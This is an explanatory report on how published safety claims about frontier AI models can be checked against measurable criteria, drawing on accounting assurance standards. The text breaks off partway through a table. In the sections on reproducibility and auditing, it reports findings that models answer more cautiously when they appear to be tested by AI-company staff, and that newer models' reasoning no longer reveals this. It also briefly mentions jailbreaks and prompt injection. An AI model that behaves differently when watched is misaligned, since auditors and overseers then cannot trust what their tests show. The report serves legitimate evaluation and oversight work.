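# Checking AI safety claims against measurable, reproducible criteria

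## What is an AI safety claim, and what does it mean to check one?

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor for the safety of their AI models by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No accepted standard specifies what those auditors should check. The White House accord behind the agreement does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could comply with assessments of very different rigour, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments.

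A safety claim is a published statement that an AI model is safe enough to release, that it falls below some threshold of danger, or that its safeguards are adequate. Developers make these claims about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and customers, insurers, investors and legislators act on the claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement about a frontier model's safety as a safety claim if it is likely to inform governance, standards or purchasing, whatever its writers intended.

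By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that can be assessed with evidence and argument. They did not use "verifiable" to mean mathematically provable. Checking a claim in this sense means gathering evidence that could have counted against it.

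### Where the claims appear

Most of the claims appear in three kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a developer's policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and commits the developer to respond when a model reaches one. Twelve leading companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. When a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with the model.

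A *system card* accompanies a particular model and reports the developer's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. The opening summary states that Fable's additional safeguards "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If "prevent" is read strictly, a single successful misuse refutes this claim, but if it is read loosely, it is hard to think of any evidence that would.

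A *risk report* is a periodic assessment of the dangers that a developer's models pose. Anthropic made these reports a requirement in the third version of its policy, in February 2026. Each must cover what the models can do, how they might cause harm and what the company does about it, and end by judging the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published an updated risk assessment and a technical report, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure in the industry, but note that Anthropic withheld key sections of the risk report from the public and that outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

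### Descriptive and normative claims

"The model refused 94 per cent of these prompts" is a descriptive claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues use this invented figure as an example, with prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. To check the claim, an outsider needs the prompts, the exact version of the model, the instructions given to the human or automated judge of the replies, and the scoring rules. The outsider can then run the test and count the refusals. People may still disagree about the count, but they will know what is in dispute.

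"The model is safe enough to release" is a normative claim, so counting alone cannot settle it. Even if the 94 per cent figure is exactly right, six harmful requests in a hundred got an answer, which may be tolerable if the requests were for insults and intolerable if they were for nerve agents. Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If each rewording had an independent 6 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would succeed at least once about 46 per cent of the time with ten rewordings and about 95 per cent of the time with fifty. Two readers can therefore accept the same figure but disagree about whether the model is safe enough to release, if one is worried about idle misuse and the other about a patient attacker.

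The missing piece is a criterion: a stated yardstick that fixes which harm is at issue, how hard the attacker tries, what rate is tolerable and, above all, what result would count as failure. The descriptive claim needs no separate yardstick because its wording already contains the test. (Accountants, who have done this sort of work for longer, apply five tests to a criterion before they agree to judge anything by it.)

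The wording of a claim does not always show whether it is descriptive or normative. Vishwarupe and colleagues, in a rule written for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, look at how authors use a number. The claim is normative if authors use the number in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue that a model should be released, that it falls on one side of a threshold or that a safeguard is adequate. A benchmark score from which nobody draws such a conclusion is descriptive. The rule is also easy to apply to company documents. A company may report the 94 per cent in a system card's appendix without drawing a conclusion from it, then use the same figure in the release announcement to argue for releasing the model.

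*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), examines the gap between a test score and the conclusion drawn from it. It recommends asking what exactly a developer is claiming, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. Some properties, such as accuracy at arithmetic, can be measured directly. Others, such as intelligence, are "constructs", abstractions that a test can only measure indirectly. A good arithmetic score supports the claim that a model will work as a calculator but gives very little support to the claim that it is intelligent. The guide deals mainly with claims about ability, but its method is also meant for claims about risk, and safety is at least as abstract as intelligence.

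Normative claims are still legitimate. Somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and a developer that published only scores would leave that decision unexplained.

### Narrative reporting

Much of what developers publish about safety is *narrative reporting*, which describes in prose the work they did and the conclusions they drew, but doesn't specify what test result would have shown those conclusions wrong. Such an account may be both true and informative. Readers can learn from it which threats the staff considered, what surprised them in testing and why they ended up reassured, and a table of scores conveys little of that.

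Developers have respectable reasons for writing this way. Anthropic argues in its policy that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore asks for strong arguments without prescribing their form, though it concedes the drawback that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Secrecy is another reason. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and they warn that auditing could itself become box-ticking or fall behind the technology. Brundage and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2020 that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

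Still, a narrative can leave a lot open, as a real example shows. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported the result of an automated assessment of "misaligned" behaviour, which covers deception by the model and cooperation with a user's misuse. It wrote that the level in Mythos 5 "was low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model. Anthropic supported this with data, including a chart in the announcement and a full description in the system card. But the sentence gives no threshold for "low" or "similar", and the same words might have been used for a rate 50% higher. The table compares each part of the sentence with a version that somebody could check. All the figures in the right-hand column are invented.

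| Anthropic's announcement | A checkable version |
|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 "was low" | In a fixed set of 2,000 scenarios, a named judge applying a published scoring guide finds misaligned behaviour in fewer than 2 per cent |
| It was "similar to that of Opus 4.8" | On the same scenarios the two models' rates differ by less than half a percentage point |
| Fable 5's alignment "will be similar", because the underlying model is the same | Fable 5, tested with its safeguards switched on, stays within the same half point |

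The last row replaces an inference with a test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is a good reason to expect similar behaviour, but running the test on Fable 5 would show whether they do behave similarly.

The claim in the right-hand column also has drawbacks. It covers only 2,000 scenarios, so a model could pass and still deceive people in a situation the test left out. Readers want to know about misaligned behaviour in general, which the narrative sentence addresses, but no finite test can settle that question. The 2 per cent limit also needs a justification, because a precise limit that nobody can justify is still arbitrary. Vishwarupe and colleagues list the missing rationale for a threshold among the usual gaps in published safety evidence.

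They propose that when evidence is too dangerous to show even to confidential reviewers, authors could still give a narrative account of the work as context or experience, but could not base a conclusion such as "below threshold" on that account. The same rule seems fair for narrative reporting generally.

### What counts as getting the same answer

People who call for checkable claims often want outsiders to "get the same answer". The phrase can refer to three different demands, and a claim can meet one but fail the others.

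*Repeatability* means that the same team can run the same test again and get the same result, within a margin of error stated beforehand. Some variation is unavoidable because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and may refuse a request one day and answer it the next. A team that got 94 per cent, then 81, then 90 would have no stable figure to publish.

A result is *reproducible* if a different team can follow the same written procedure and get the same result within the stated error. This is harder because the second team lacks whatever the original team knew but did not write down, such as which version of the model it used or how it scored a reply that opens with a refusal and then supplies half the recipe. Testing AI also adds a complication that testing steel or milk does not, because a model's answers can depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent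 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be talking to them. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Two teams could therefore follow the same protocol exactly and get different figures because the model had different information about who they were. A protocol for testing such a system presumably has to fix what information the model receives about the tester.

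*Agreement in conclusions* means reaching the same verdict. Two auditors might both measure 94 per cent and still disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate. Under the threshold in Anthropic's policy, for example, both could accept every test result and still differ over whether an attacker had become "significantly" more likely to succeed. More testing will not resolve a disagreement about what that word means, though a criterion that defines it might.

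Auditors can also agree without a reproducible test. If two auditors read the same risk report and find it persuasive, both will endorse it, but their agreement is mostly evidence of how well the developer writes and what the auditors already believed. A claim can meet all three demands and still be false. For example, if a scoring program counted every reply containing the word "sorry" as a refusal, each team that used it would get the same inflated refusal rate, and any number of auditors could agree on the wrong verdict.

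For that reason, some checks avoid repeating the developer's test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes "confirmation", in which outsiders examine how the developer carried out its own assessment and may replicate it, from "robustness" assessments, in which they test the same safety claim with their own methods. A failed replication means something is wrong with the original result or the written procedure, but if a different method gives a different answer, both measurements may be sound and may have measured different things.

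### Who does the checking

Anyone can read a system card and ask whether the tests in it support the conclusion. Readers are the largest group of checkers, but they are also the worst equipped. As Brundage and colleagues observe, published information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader judge whether the results apply beyond that test and whether the company softened or left out bad news.

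*Evaluators* run tests on the model itself. Some use only the public product. Others get deeper access from the developer, usually under a one-off contract whose terms the public seldom sees. The developer can then have a large say in the timing and scope of the tests and in what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator may report only the measurement and leave the verdict to someone else.

Government institutes do similar work with a public mandate. OpenAI lists two of them among its external evaluators, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues prefer not to rely on governments alone, because governments would then need all the technical skill, staff and speed the job demands.

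An *auditor* judges the developer's claims against criteria and issues a conclusion that other people can rely on. Opinions differ on how much access an auditor needs. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a recent book's definition of auditing as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. A researcher with only public access to a chatbot could meet this definition. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep, secure access to non-public information. They also want auditors to give every audit one of four assurance levels, according to how much confidence its conclusion deserves. The lowest level matches the best current practice. The highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

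Auditors do not agree on what they need to see. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has done around 30 audits of AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors chiefly need access to people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something similar, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company. Chiodo objects that auditors who share desks and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Working closely with staff helps auditors understand a claim, but it may also make them worse at judging it.

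The scope of a test matters as much as the tester's access. Desai describes a firm that accepts a narrow assignment, completes it and reports favourably. Customers then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. They could avoid this mistake only if the report listed which safeguards the firm had examined and which it had left out.

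## What makes a safety criterion measurable?

Accountants regularly audit things other than accounts, such as a company's sustainability record or its compliance with a law. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for this work, requires an auditor to judge whether the audit's criteria are suitable before accepting the job. If they are unsuitable and the client will not change them, the auditor must decline. If a law requires the auditor to go ahead anyway, the report may not claim to follow ISAE 3000.

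### Five requirements

IAASB expects suitable criteria to have five characteristics:

- *Relevance*: the results help the report's intended users to make decisions.
- *Completeness*: the results omit no relevant factor that might reasonably affect those decisions.
- *Reliability*: the criteria allow "reasonably consistent measurement or evaluation" when different auditors use them in similar circumstances.
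- *Neutrality*: the results are free from bias.
- *Understandability*: the intended users can understand the results.

"Reliability" here refers to how consistently different auditors can apply the same criterion, so a criterion can be reliable even if the thing it measures is erratic. The word "reasonably" leaves room for professional judgement, but IAASB rejects "vague descriptions of expectations or judgments of an individual's experiences". Anthropic's announcement that misaligned behaviour "was low" would not work as a criterion under this rule, because auditors would have to decide for themselves what "low" meant.

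Two suitable criteria for the same thing can give different results. IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction. One company might count the complaints that customers acknowledge were resolved to their satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases in the three months after a first sale. A company that handles complaints well but sells a poor product would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. An audit conclusion therefore applies only to the criterion used, which is why IAASB also requires that the intended users can see that criterion.

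Criteria can come from a law, an expert body, a journal article, a commercial product or a document written for the occasion. IAASB calls criteria "established" if they appear in law or if a recognised expert body issued them through a transparent process, and it presumes they are suitable as long as they are relevant to what the users need to know. The criteria for SOC 2, under which American accountants report on how service companies protect customers' data, go through such a process. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has published a draft update and is taking public comments until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

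Auditors can't presume that criteria developed for a single engagement are suitable. They have to test them against the five characteristics, and the criteria are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its users. The IAASB would also like the users or the client to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, observes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that most criteria in AI auditing are still developed for single engagements. New AI audits therefore start with a debate about whether the criteria are suitable, which the auditor of a SOC 2 report can mostly skip.

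### The parts of a criterion, filled in for cyber risk

The IAASB does not provide a template for criteria. A criterion for an AI model needs at least eight parts, and the table shows them for the claim "the model poses low cyber risk". Model X and all the numbers are invented.

| Part | What it settles | Entry for Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which system the claim covers | The version of 1 December 2026, used through the public interface with the same safeguards that customers get |
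| Property | What the claim is about | Ability to take a user with no security training through a break-in to a small company's network |
| Metric | What the testers count | The share of attempts that end with a copy of a marked file from inside the network |
| Procedure | How they get the count | One attempt on each of 300 simulated networks, a random draw from a sealed pool that an outside body built. Fixed scripts for the user's messages, including known tricks for getting past safeguards. Eight hours per attempt |
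| Threshold | How much is too much | A true success rate of 5 per cent |
| Allowed error | How often luck may mislead the testers | At most a 5 per cent chance of passing a model whose true rate is 5 per cent or more |
| Decision rule | Which results lead to which verdict | Eight successes or fewer: criterion met. Nine or more, or an unfinished test: criterion not met |
| Lapse | When the verdict stops counting | On 1 June 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its safeguards |

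To pass, a model must succeed no more than eight times in 300 attempts, even though 5 per cent of 300 is fifteen. The cut-off is this low because a model with a true success rate of exactly 5 per cent would, by chance, succeed eight or fewer times in about 3.4 per cent of tests, and nine or fewer times in about 6.5 per cent. Only the first figure is within the allowed error of 5 per cent. A model that succeeds nine times therefore does not pass, although its observed rate of 3 per cent is below the 5 per cent threshold.

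This caution means that a model with a true rate of 2 per cent, well under the threshold, would still fail about 15 per cent of tests. With only 60 attempts, the cut-off would drop to zero successes, and the same model would fail about 70 per cent of the time. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for a larger test. They should have to choose its size in advance, though, because anyone who may repeat a test until it comes out well will eventually pass. A failure under this rule shows only that the testers could not establish a low rate, so the true rate may still be under the threshold.

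The lapse date for a finding is easy to forget. IAASB notes that a report on a company's internal controls may need to warn readers that past effectiveness is no guide to later periods, because conditions change and compliance slips. Brundage and colleagues want a stronger rule for AI, where an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would include the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails.

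### Testing the criterion against the five requirements

The criterion is *relevant* to an insurer that covers small companies against hacking, because the insurer could use the result. It would be little use to the operator of an electricity grid, whose network is very different from those in the pool. Even the insurer would want to know why the threshold is 5 per cent, and might reasonably ask for one based on expected losses.

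The criterion fails on *completeness* if the claim it supports is still "low cyber risk". The test leaves out the expert who uses Model X to find unknown software flaws faster, the fraudster who uses it to write a million convincing emails, and the thief who steals the model and runs it without safeguards. It also leaves out the developer's own staff, who may use a version with fewer restrictions. A rate per attempt also doesn't limit how many companies an attacker can try.

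If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, IAASB allows the auditor to report on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. The developer of Model X could then claim only that the model met a stated criterion for break-ins to small networks, not that it "poses low cyber risk". IAASB also advises auditors to consider whether the client has picked a flattering part of the subject. Its example is a company that seeks assurance on programmes with good environmental results but does not report on more significant ones with worse results. Similarly, a developer whose model was mediocre at break-ins but superb at finding software flaws could seek assurance only on break-ins.

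The criterion does well on *reliability*, mainly because the metric is simple. At the end of an attempt, the testers either have the marked file or they don't. The fixed scripts also help, because two teams will send the same messages. If the scripts also fix what the model learns about its user, they address Transluce's finding that models tend to answer some kinds of user more cautiously. But a real attacker improvises. A team of skilled testers who could do the same would probably get more out of Model X than any script, and two such teams would probably get different amounts. The scripts make results more consistent between auditors but the test less realistic, so the measured rate is likely an underestimate of what a determined person could do.

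*Neutrality* depends on who built the pool of networks. If the developer chose them, it could pick ones that its model handles badly; if it had seen them, it could train the model to refuse those tasks. This is why an outside body builds the pool and keeps it sealed. The sealing does not conflict with IAASB's rule that users must have access to the criteria, because the developer can publish the whole table, including the scoring rules, while the outside body keeps the individual networks secret.

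The criterion is *understandable* only with some explanation. Many readers would take "below 5 per cent" as the chance that someone will hack them, so the report would have to define the figure as the share of scripted attempts that succeed against simulated networks.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Once the criterion is fixed, the auditor and the client have to agree on how much work the auditor will do. The developer may run the 300 attempts and have the auditor check the result, or the auditor may run them. IAASB calls the first arrangement an attestation engagement and the second a direct engagement. Each can give either of two levels of assurance.

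To give *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the developer's statement that Model X met the criterion is fairly stated, in all material respects." To give *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The auditor then states a negative conclusion, that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the developer's statement is wrong.

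For reasonable assurance, the auditor of Model X might rerun a large sample of the attempts, inspect the raw logs and test whether the developer's staff could have deleted an awkward result. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the staff, read the summary figures and look into anything odd. The negative wording of a limited-assurance conclusion is accurate but easy to misread, because an auditor who checks less will usually find fewer problems. The IAASB therefore expects a limited-assurance report to describe the work in more detail, so that readers can judge how much weight to give the absence of findings. Limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable assurance.

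IAASB holds that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified, so neither level corresponds to a percentage. It describes even reasonable assurance as less than absolute, because auditors test selectively and rely on evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. The 5 per cent in Model X's criterion covers only chance variation in the 300 attempts, not the possibility that the developer doctored the logs or that the auditor misread them.

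Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a client cannot solve the problem by asking for the cheaper service. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, sets the same rule. An auditor may not substitute the lighter review for the full examination if competent people could not get materially similar results from the criteria.

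### Criteria without numbers

A measurable criterion need not contain figures, though Model X's contains many. The PCAOB lists "measurability" among its requirements and defines it as permitting "reasonably consistent measurements, qualitative or quantitative". Auditors have to ask whether a criterion is precise enough for competent people using it to get materially similar results. They should refuse the work if the criterion is "so subjective or vague" that those people could not.

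A yes/no check can be measurable. Suppose a developer says that nobody can copy its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without a second person's approval. The criterion might be that the log shows two named approvals for every copy made between January and June, and that a single exception counts as failure. Two auditors with the same log should reach the same answer, but they would still have to verify that the log records every copy, which is harder.

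A criterion can also be measurable if it uses an anchored rubric, which is a scale with a concrete description for each grade. A rubric for grading replies to requests for help with hacking might give 0 to a refusal, 1 to general information found in textbooks, 2 to a reply that identifies a usable weakness in the target, and 3 to a working attack. Graders will disagree about some replies, mostly at the boundary between 1 and 2, and the criterion should specify how much disagreement is acceptable. But they will disagree much less than if they rated "harmfulness" from 0 to 3 with no descriptions.

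Conversely, a criterion is not measurable just because it produces a number. If an expert puts the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 3 per cent but cannot say how another expert would arrive at the same figure, the estimate is closer to the personal judgements that IAASB rules out than to a measurement. PCAOB is somewhat more lenient about forecasts, expecting a wider range of reasonable estimates for them than for hard data such as a portfolio's past return. It also concedes that auditors will not always reach the same conclusion even with suitable criteria, because applying them often takes considerable judgement. That concession matters for AI safety because many of the claims people care about most are forecasts.

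### Certifying the management

The check on copies of the weights covers what people in a company do. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, extends that approach to the whole organisation, including its governance structures, policies, risk management and documentation. A certificate shows that the company's management system conforms to the standard, but not how any model behaves. In Brown's example, an organisation with excellent paperwork deploys a hiring system that produces biased results, and an audit of the management system misses the bias.

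KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained ISO 42001 certification for its management of AI, then certification under a separate scheme, AIUC-1, for one of its products, aIQ Capture (KPMG, 2026). The AIUC-1 process involved more than 900 technical tests, including tests for false statements and for "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. These tests at least examine behaviour, but the number of tests is not a criterion. A customer would also want to know how many failures would have prevented certification.

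AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also accredits the auditors who apply it. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC partnered in October 2026 on a certification that they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 testing, which Desai says will include quarterly retests. The certification is aimed at companies that use AI in their business. A claim that a frontier model could not help someone cause a catastrophe would need different criteria.

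### Are the criteria missing, or the machinery?

Brown thinks AI auditing can use the rules accountants have developed over decades for auditor independence, the evidence an opinion requires, the contents of a report and quality control within firms. Brown worries that people who redo this work for AI will waste time and end up with weaker rules. In Brown's view, what AI auditing lacks is criteria specific enough to test. An auditor can test whether a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a tolerance set by a named standard, but not whether "the system is fair". Brown's main evidence is the experience of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, where, Brown says, the auditing framework was ready but the criteria were not.

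BABL AI sells audits under ISAE 3000 and, by Brown's account, campaigned for the European Commission to base those EU audits on the standard. The argument is therefore convenient for the firm, but the Model X example mostly supports it. ISAE 3000 can accommodate every row of the table, and checking the criterion against its five requirements quickly reveals the criterion's weak points. The requirements don't help in choosing the 5 per cent threshold or the 300 attempts. Brown admits as much, noting that accountants developed their methods for things that mostly stay the same, whereas an AI system's output varies from one run to the next, and that questions such as "How many inferences constitute a sufficient sample?" have no settled answer. (An inference here is one run of the model.) Brown adds that few people have both an auditor's training and the technical skill to test a model.

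Accountants have already filled a similar gap for sustainability reports. IAASB's dedicated standard, ISSA 5000, takes effect for reporting periods from 15 December 2026 and replaces a narrower one on greenhouse gases, according to FM magazine's *IAASB withdraws one standard after approval of broader one*. But ISSA 5000 covers how auditors do the work. They can take the criteria themselves from established sustainability frameworks such as GRI, which Brown describes as mature and widely accepted, whereas AI safety has no counterpart to these frameworks.

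Brundage and colleagues want more new oversight structures than Brown does. They propose an accreditation programme specifically for frontier AI auditors, four assurance levels of their own, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. One of their reasons is that much of the danger lies outside any single product, for example in how a company uses its unreleased models internally. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation and keep monitoring it between audits. Several of the co-authors work for bodies that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

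The behaviour of the models strengthens their case. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised who was talking to them. Newer models' reasoning no longer shows this, which makes any change in behaviour harder to spot, and Steinhardt said the field does not really know how to solve the problem. Unlike a financial ledger, a model may behave better when it is examined. Rules on independence and the wording of opinions won't catch this, and it is not obvious that a new accreditation body would either. Someone still has to invent a test that will, and both camps agree that such technical work is needed.

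They disagree more about who should choose the criterion. In an American attestation engagement, the client or the party responsible for the subject chooses it, and the auditor then judges whether it is suitable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set metrics and criteria themselves, rather than only validate a company's choices. They worry that a developer could pick an easy criterion for itself, which is reasonable. But if every auditor uses a different criterion, two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same model, just as the two measures of customer satisfaction can give opposite results. A shared criterion from a body that is neither the developer nor the auditor would avoid both problems, but nobody has yet issued one for frontier models that auditors could presume suitable. The companies in the White House accord have set dates in January for control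 standards, after the deadline for hiring their auditors, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

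## How many published safety claims can an outsider check?

By the most direct count so far, an outsider can check about one in five published safety claims. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. It used a six-field rubric to assess whether someone could validate each claim using only the information the developer released with it. Thirteen claims (21 per cent) were directly verifiable.

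The most common reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the test. A developer could fix the wording with some editing and the description with a few more pages, but access is harder to provide because it usually requires a contract and some trust.

Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few to estimate the share precisely. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 33 per cent. The 21 per cent figure also covers claims about performance and reliability, not just safety.

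Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* covers 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They come from 68 model cards (short documents that accompany a model) on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1 per cent of all the claims were well supported and 20.1 per cent were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3 per cent were well supported and 28.1 per cent were unsubstantiated. The overall figures include the safety claims, so the gap between safety claims and the rest is wider than the difference between these figures.

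Mahule gives a margin of error for the overall share, from 33.5 to 42.8 per cent. It accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for the possibility that another scorer would have graded them differently. Cards on Hugging Face may also be quite unlike the long documents that frontier developers publish. Still, two studies with different samples and criteria both found that most claims fell short.

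A claim that falls short of the criteria may still be true. Samadi (2026) argues in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* that developers' safety documents let outsiders inspect their claims, though the documents do not verify that a model is safe.

### Do the claims that matter most have the least support?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure as a claim becomes more consequential, but in frontier AI safety the reverse is often true. They call this an "evidential inversion". To support it, they use invented examples of five types of claim and list what a checker would need and what developers usually leave out.

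| Example of a claim | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts | Prompts, model version, judging and scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| Training on human feedback cut toxic output by 80 per cent | The model before that training, the training settings, the "reward model" that scored its answers, the test code | Reward model and test code |
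| Outside testers found no extra help with weapons of mass destruction above a threshold | Test protocol, scope of the tests, the threshold and the reason for it | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| The model refuses 99 per cent of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past its safeguards) | Jailbreaks, model version, scoring guide, the written principles used in training | Jailbreaks and scoring guide |
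| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, scoring criteria, raters' qualifications | A clear method, and any testers from outside the company |

Vishwarupe and colleagues rank five kinds of result by consequence. Scores on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, rank lowest, and researchers typically share the code, the model and a fixed test set. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, come next and are moderately reproducible. Safety test scores are more consequential but less reproducible, followed by summaries of attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Conclusions about risk to society as a whole rank highest, and they rate the reproducibility of these conclusions as "near zero".

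This ranking is their own assessment. They draw on two published indices of company conduct, but they did not score a sample of claims for consequence and reproducibility and compare the scores. The table has five rows and no counts, so it illustrates the argument but cannot be used to test it.

The row on HarmBench scores is also questionable. Vishwarupe and colleagues rate the reproducibility of these scores as low and list the prompts behind them as typically withheld, though HarmBench is a public collection. Yet in a made-up conference submission in their appendix, they treat a rise in refusals on public HarmBench prompts from 71 to 94 per cent as fully reproducible. Both ratings can be right, because a HarmBench score is easy to reproduce if the developer names the model version and the scoring rules, and hard if it publishes only the percentage. But then the rating reflects the developer's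 reporting habits more than the type of claim.

Even if the pattern is real, how consequential a claim is may not be the cause. The claims near the top of the ranking are also the broadest, their test materials are the most dangerous to publish, and many of them are negative, which makes them hard to prove. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first widely deployed model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, this means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Few claims about a model are more consequential, but an outsider with the same tools and access could confirm this one by watching the model do it, whereas no single demonstration could confirm that a model *lacks* the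 ability.

Mahule's figures give the argument some support, since safety claims did worse than claims in general. But they compare kinds of claim and do not rate how consequential each claim is. A proper test would have one group rate how consequential each claim in a sample is, and a second group, unaware of those ratings, rate how easily each can be checked.

Vishwarupe and colleagues think that safety evaluations can be made reproducible, but that reproducibility remains optional and unstandardised. They point to one evaluation that Anthropic ran on a fixed collection of about 100,000 human-verified web documents so that others could reproduce the results.

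### What the companies disclose

Checking a claim often requires background about the model, such as what data it learned from. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of how much of this background they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. The project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), gives the 2025 average as 41, 4 points above the 2023 figure.

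Part of the fall comes from a change in measurement. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* qualifies the comparison by noting that the researchers added indicators for 2025 and made several existing ones stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. This method may still overlook disclosures that a company would have pointed out.

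The method probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though, because companies moved in different directions under the same rules. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. IBM and Writer both improved significantly, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the project's history. Midjourney and xAI share the lowest, 14. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the Index covers. But Stanford CRFM found that companies selling only to other businesses are much more open than the rest, so a company with a consumer chatbot may face different pressures.

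Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Companies in general were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release.

These scores are only a rough guide to whether an outsider can check a safety claim. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, but both release their models' weights, so an outsider can download the exact model and test it. A company could also gain points for describing its training data while calling its model's risks "low" without defining the term.

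### Sorting the statements in one system card

The table quotes eight statements from the executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, and groups them by what an outsider would need to check them. The statements were chosen for variety, so the proportion in each group doesn't show how common such claims are.

| Statement | Can an outsider check it? | Why |
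|---|---|---|
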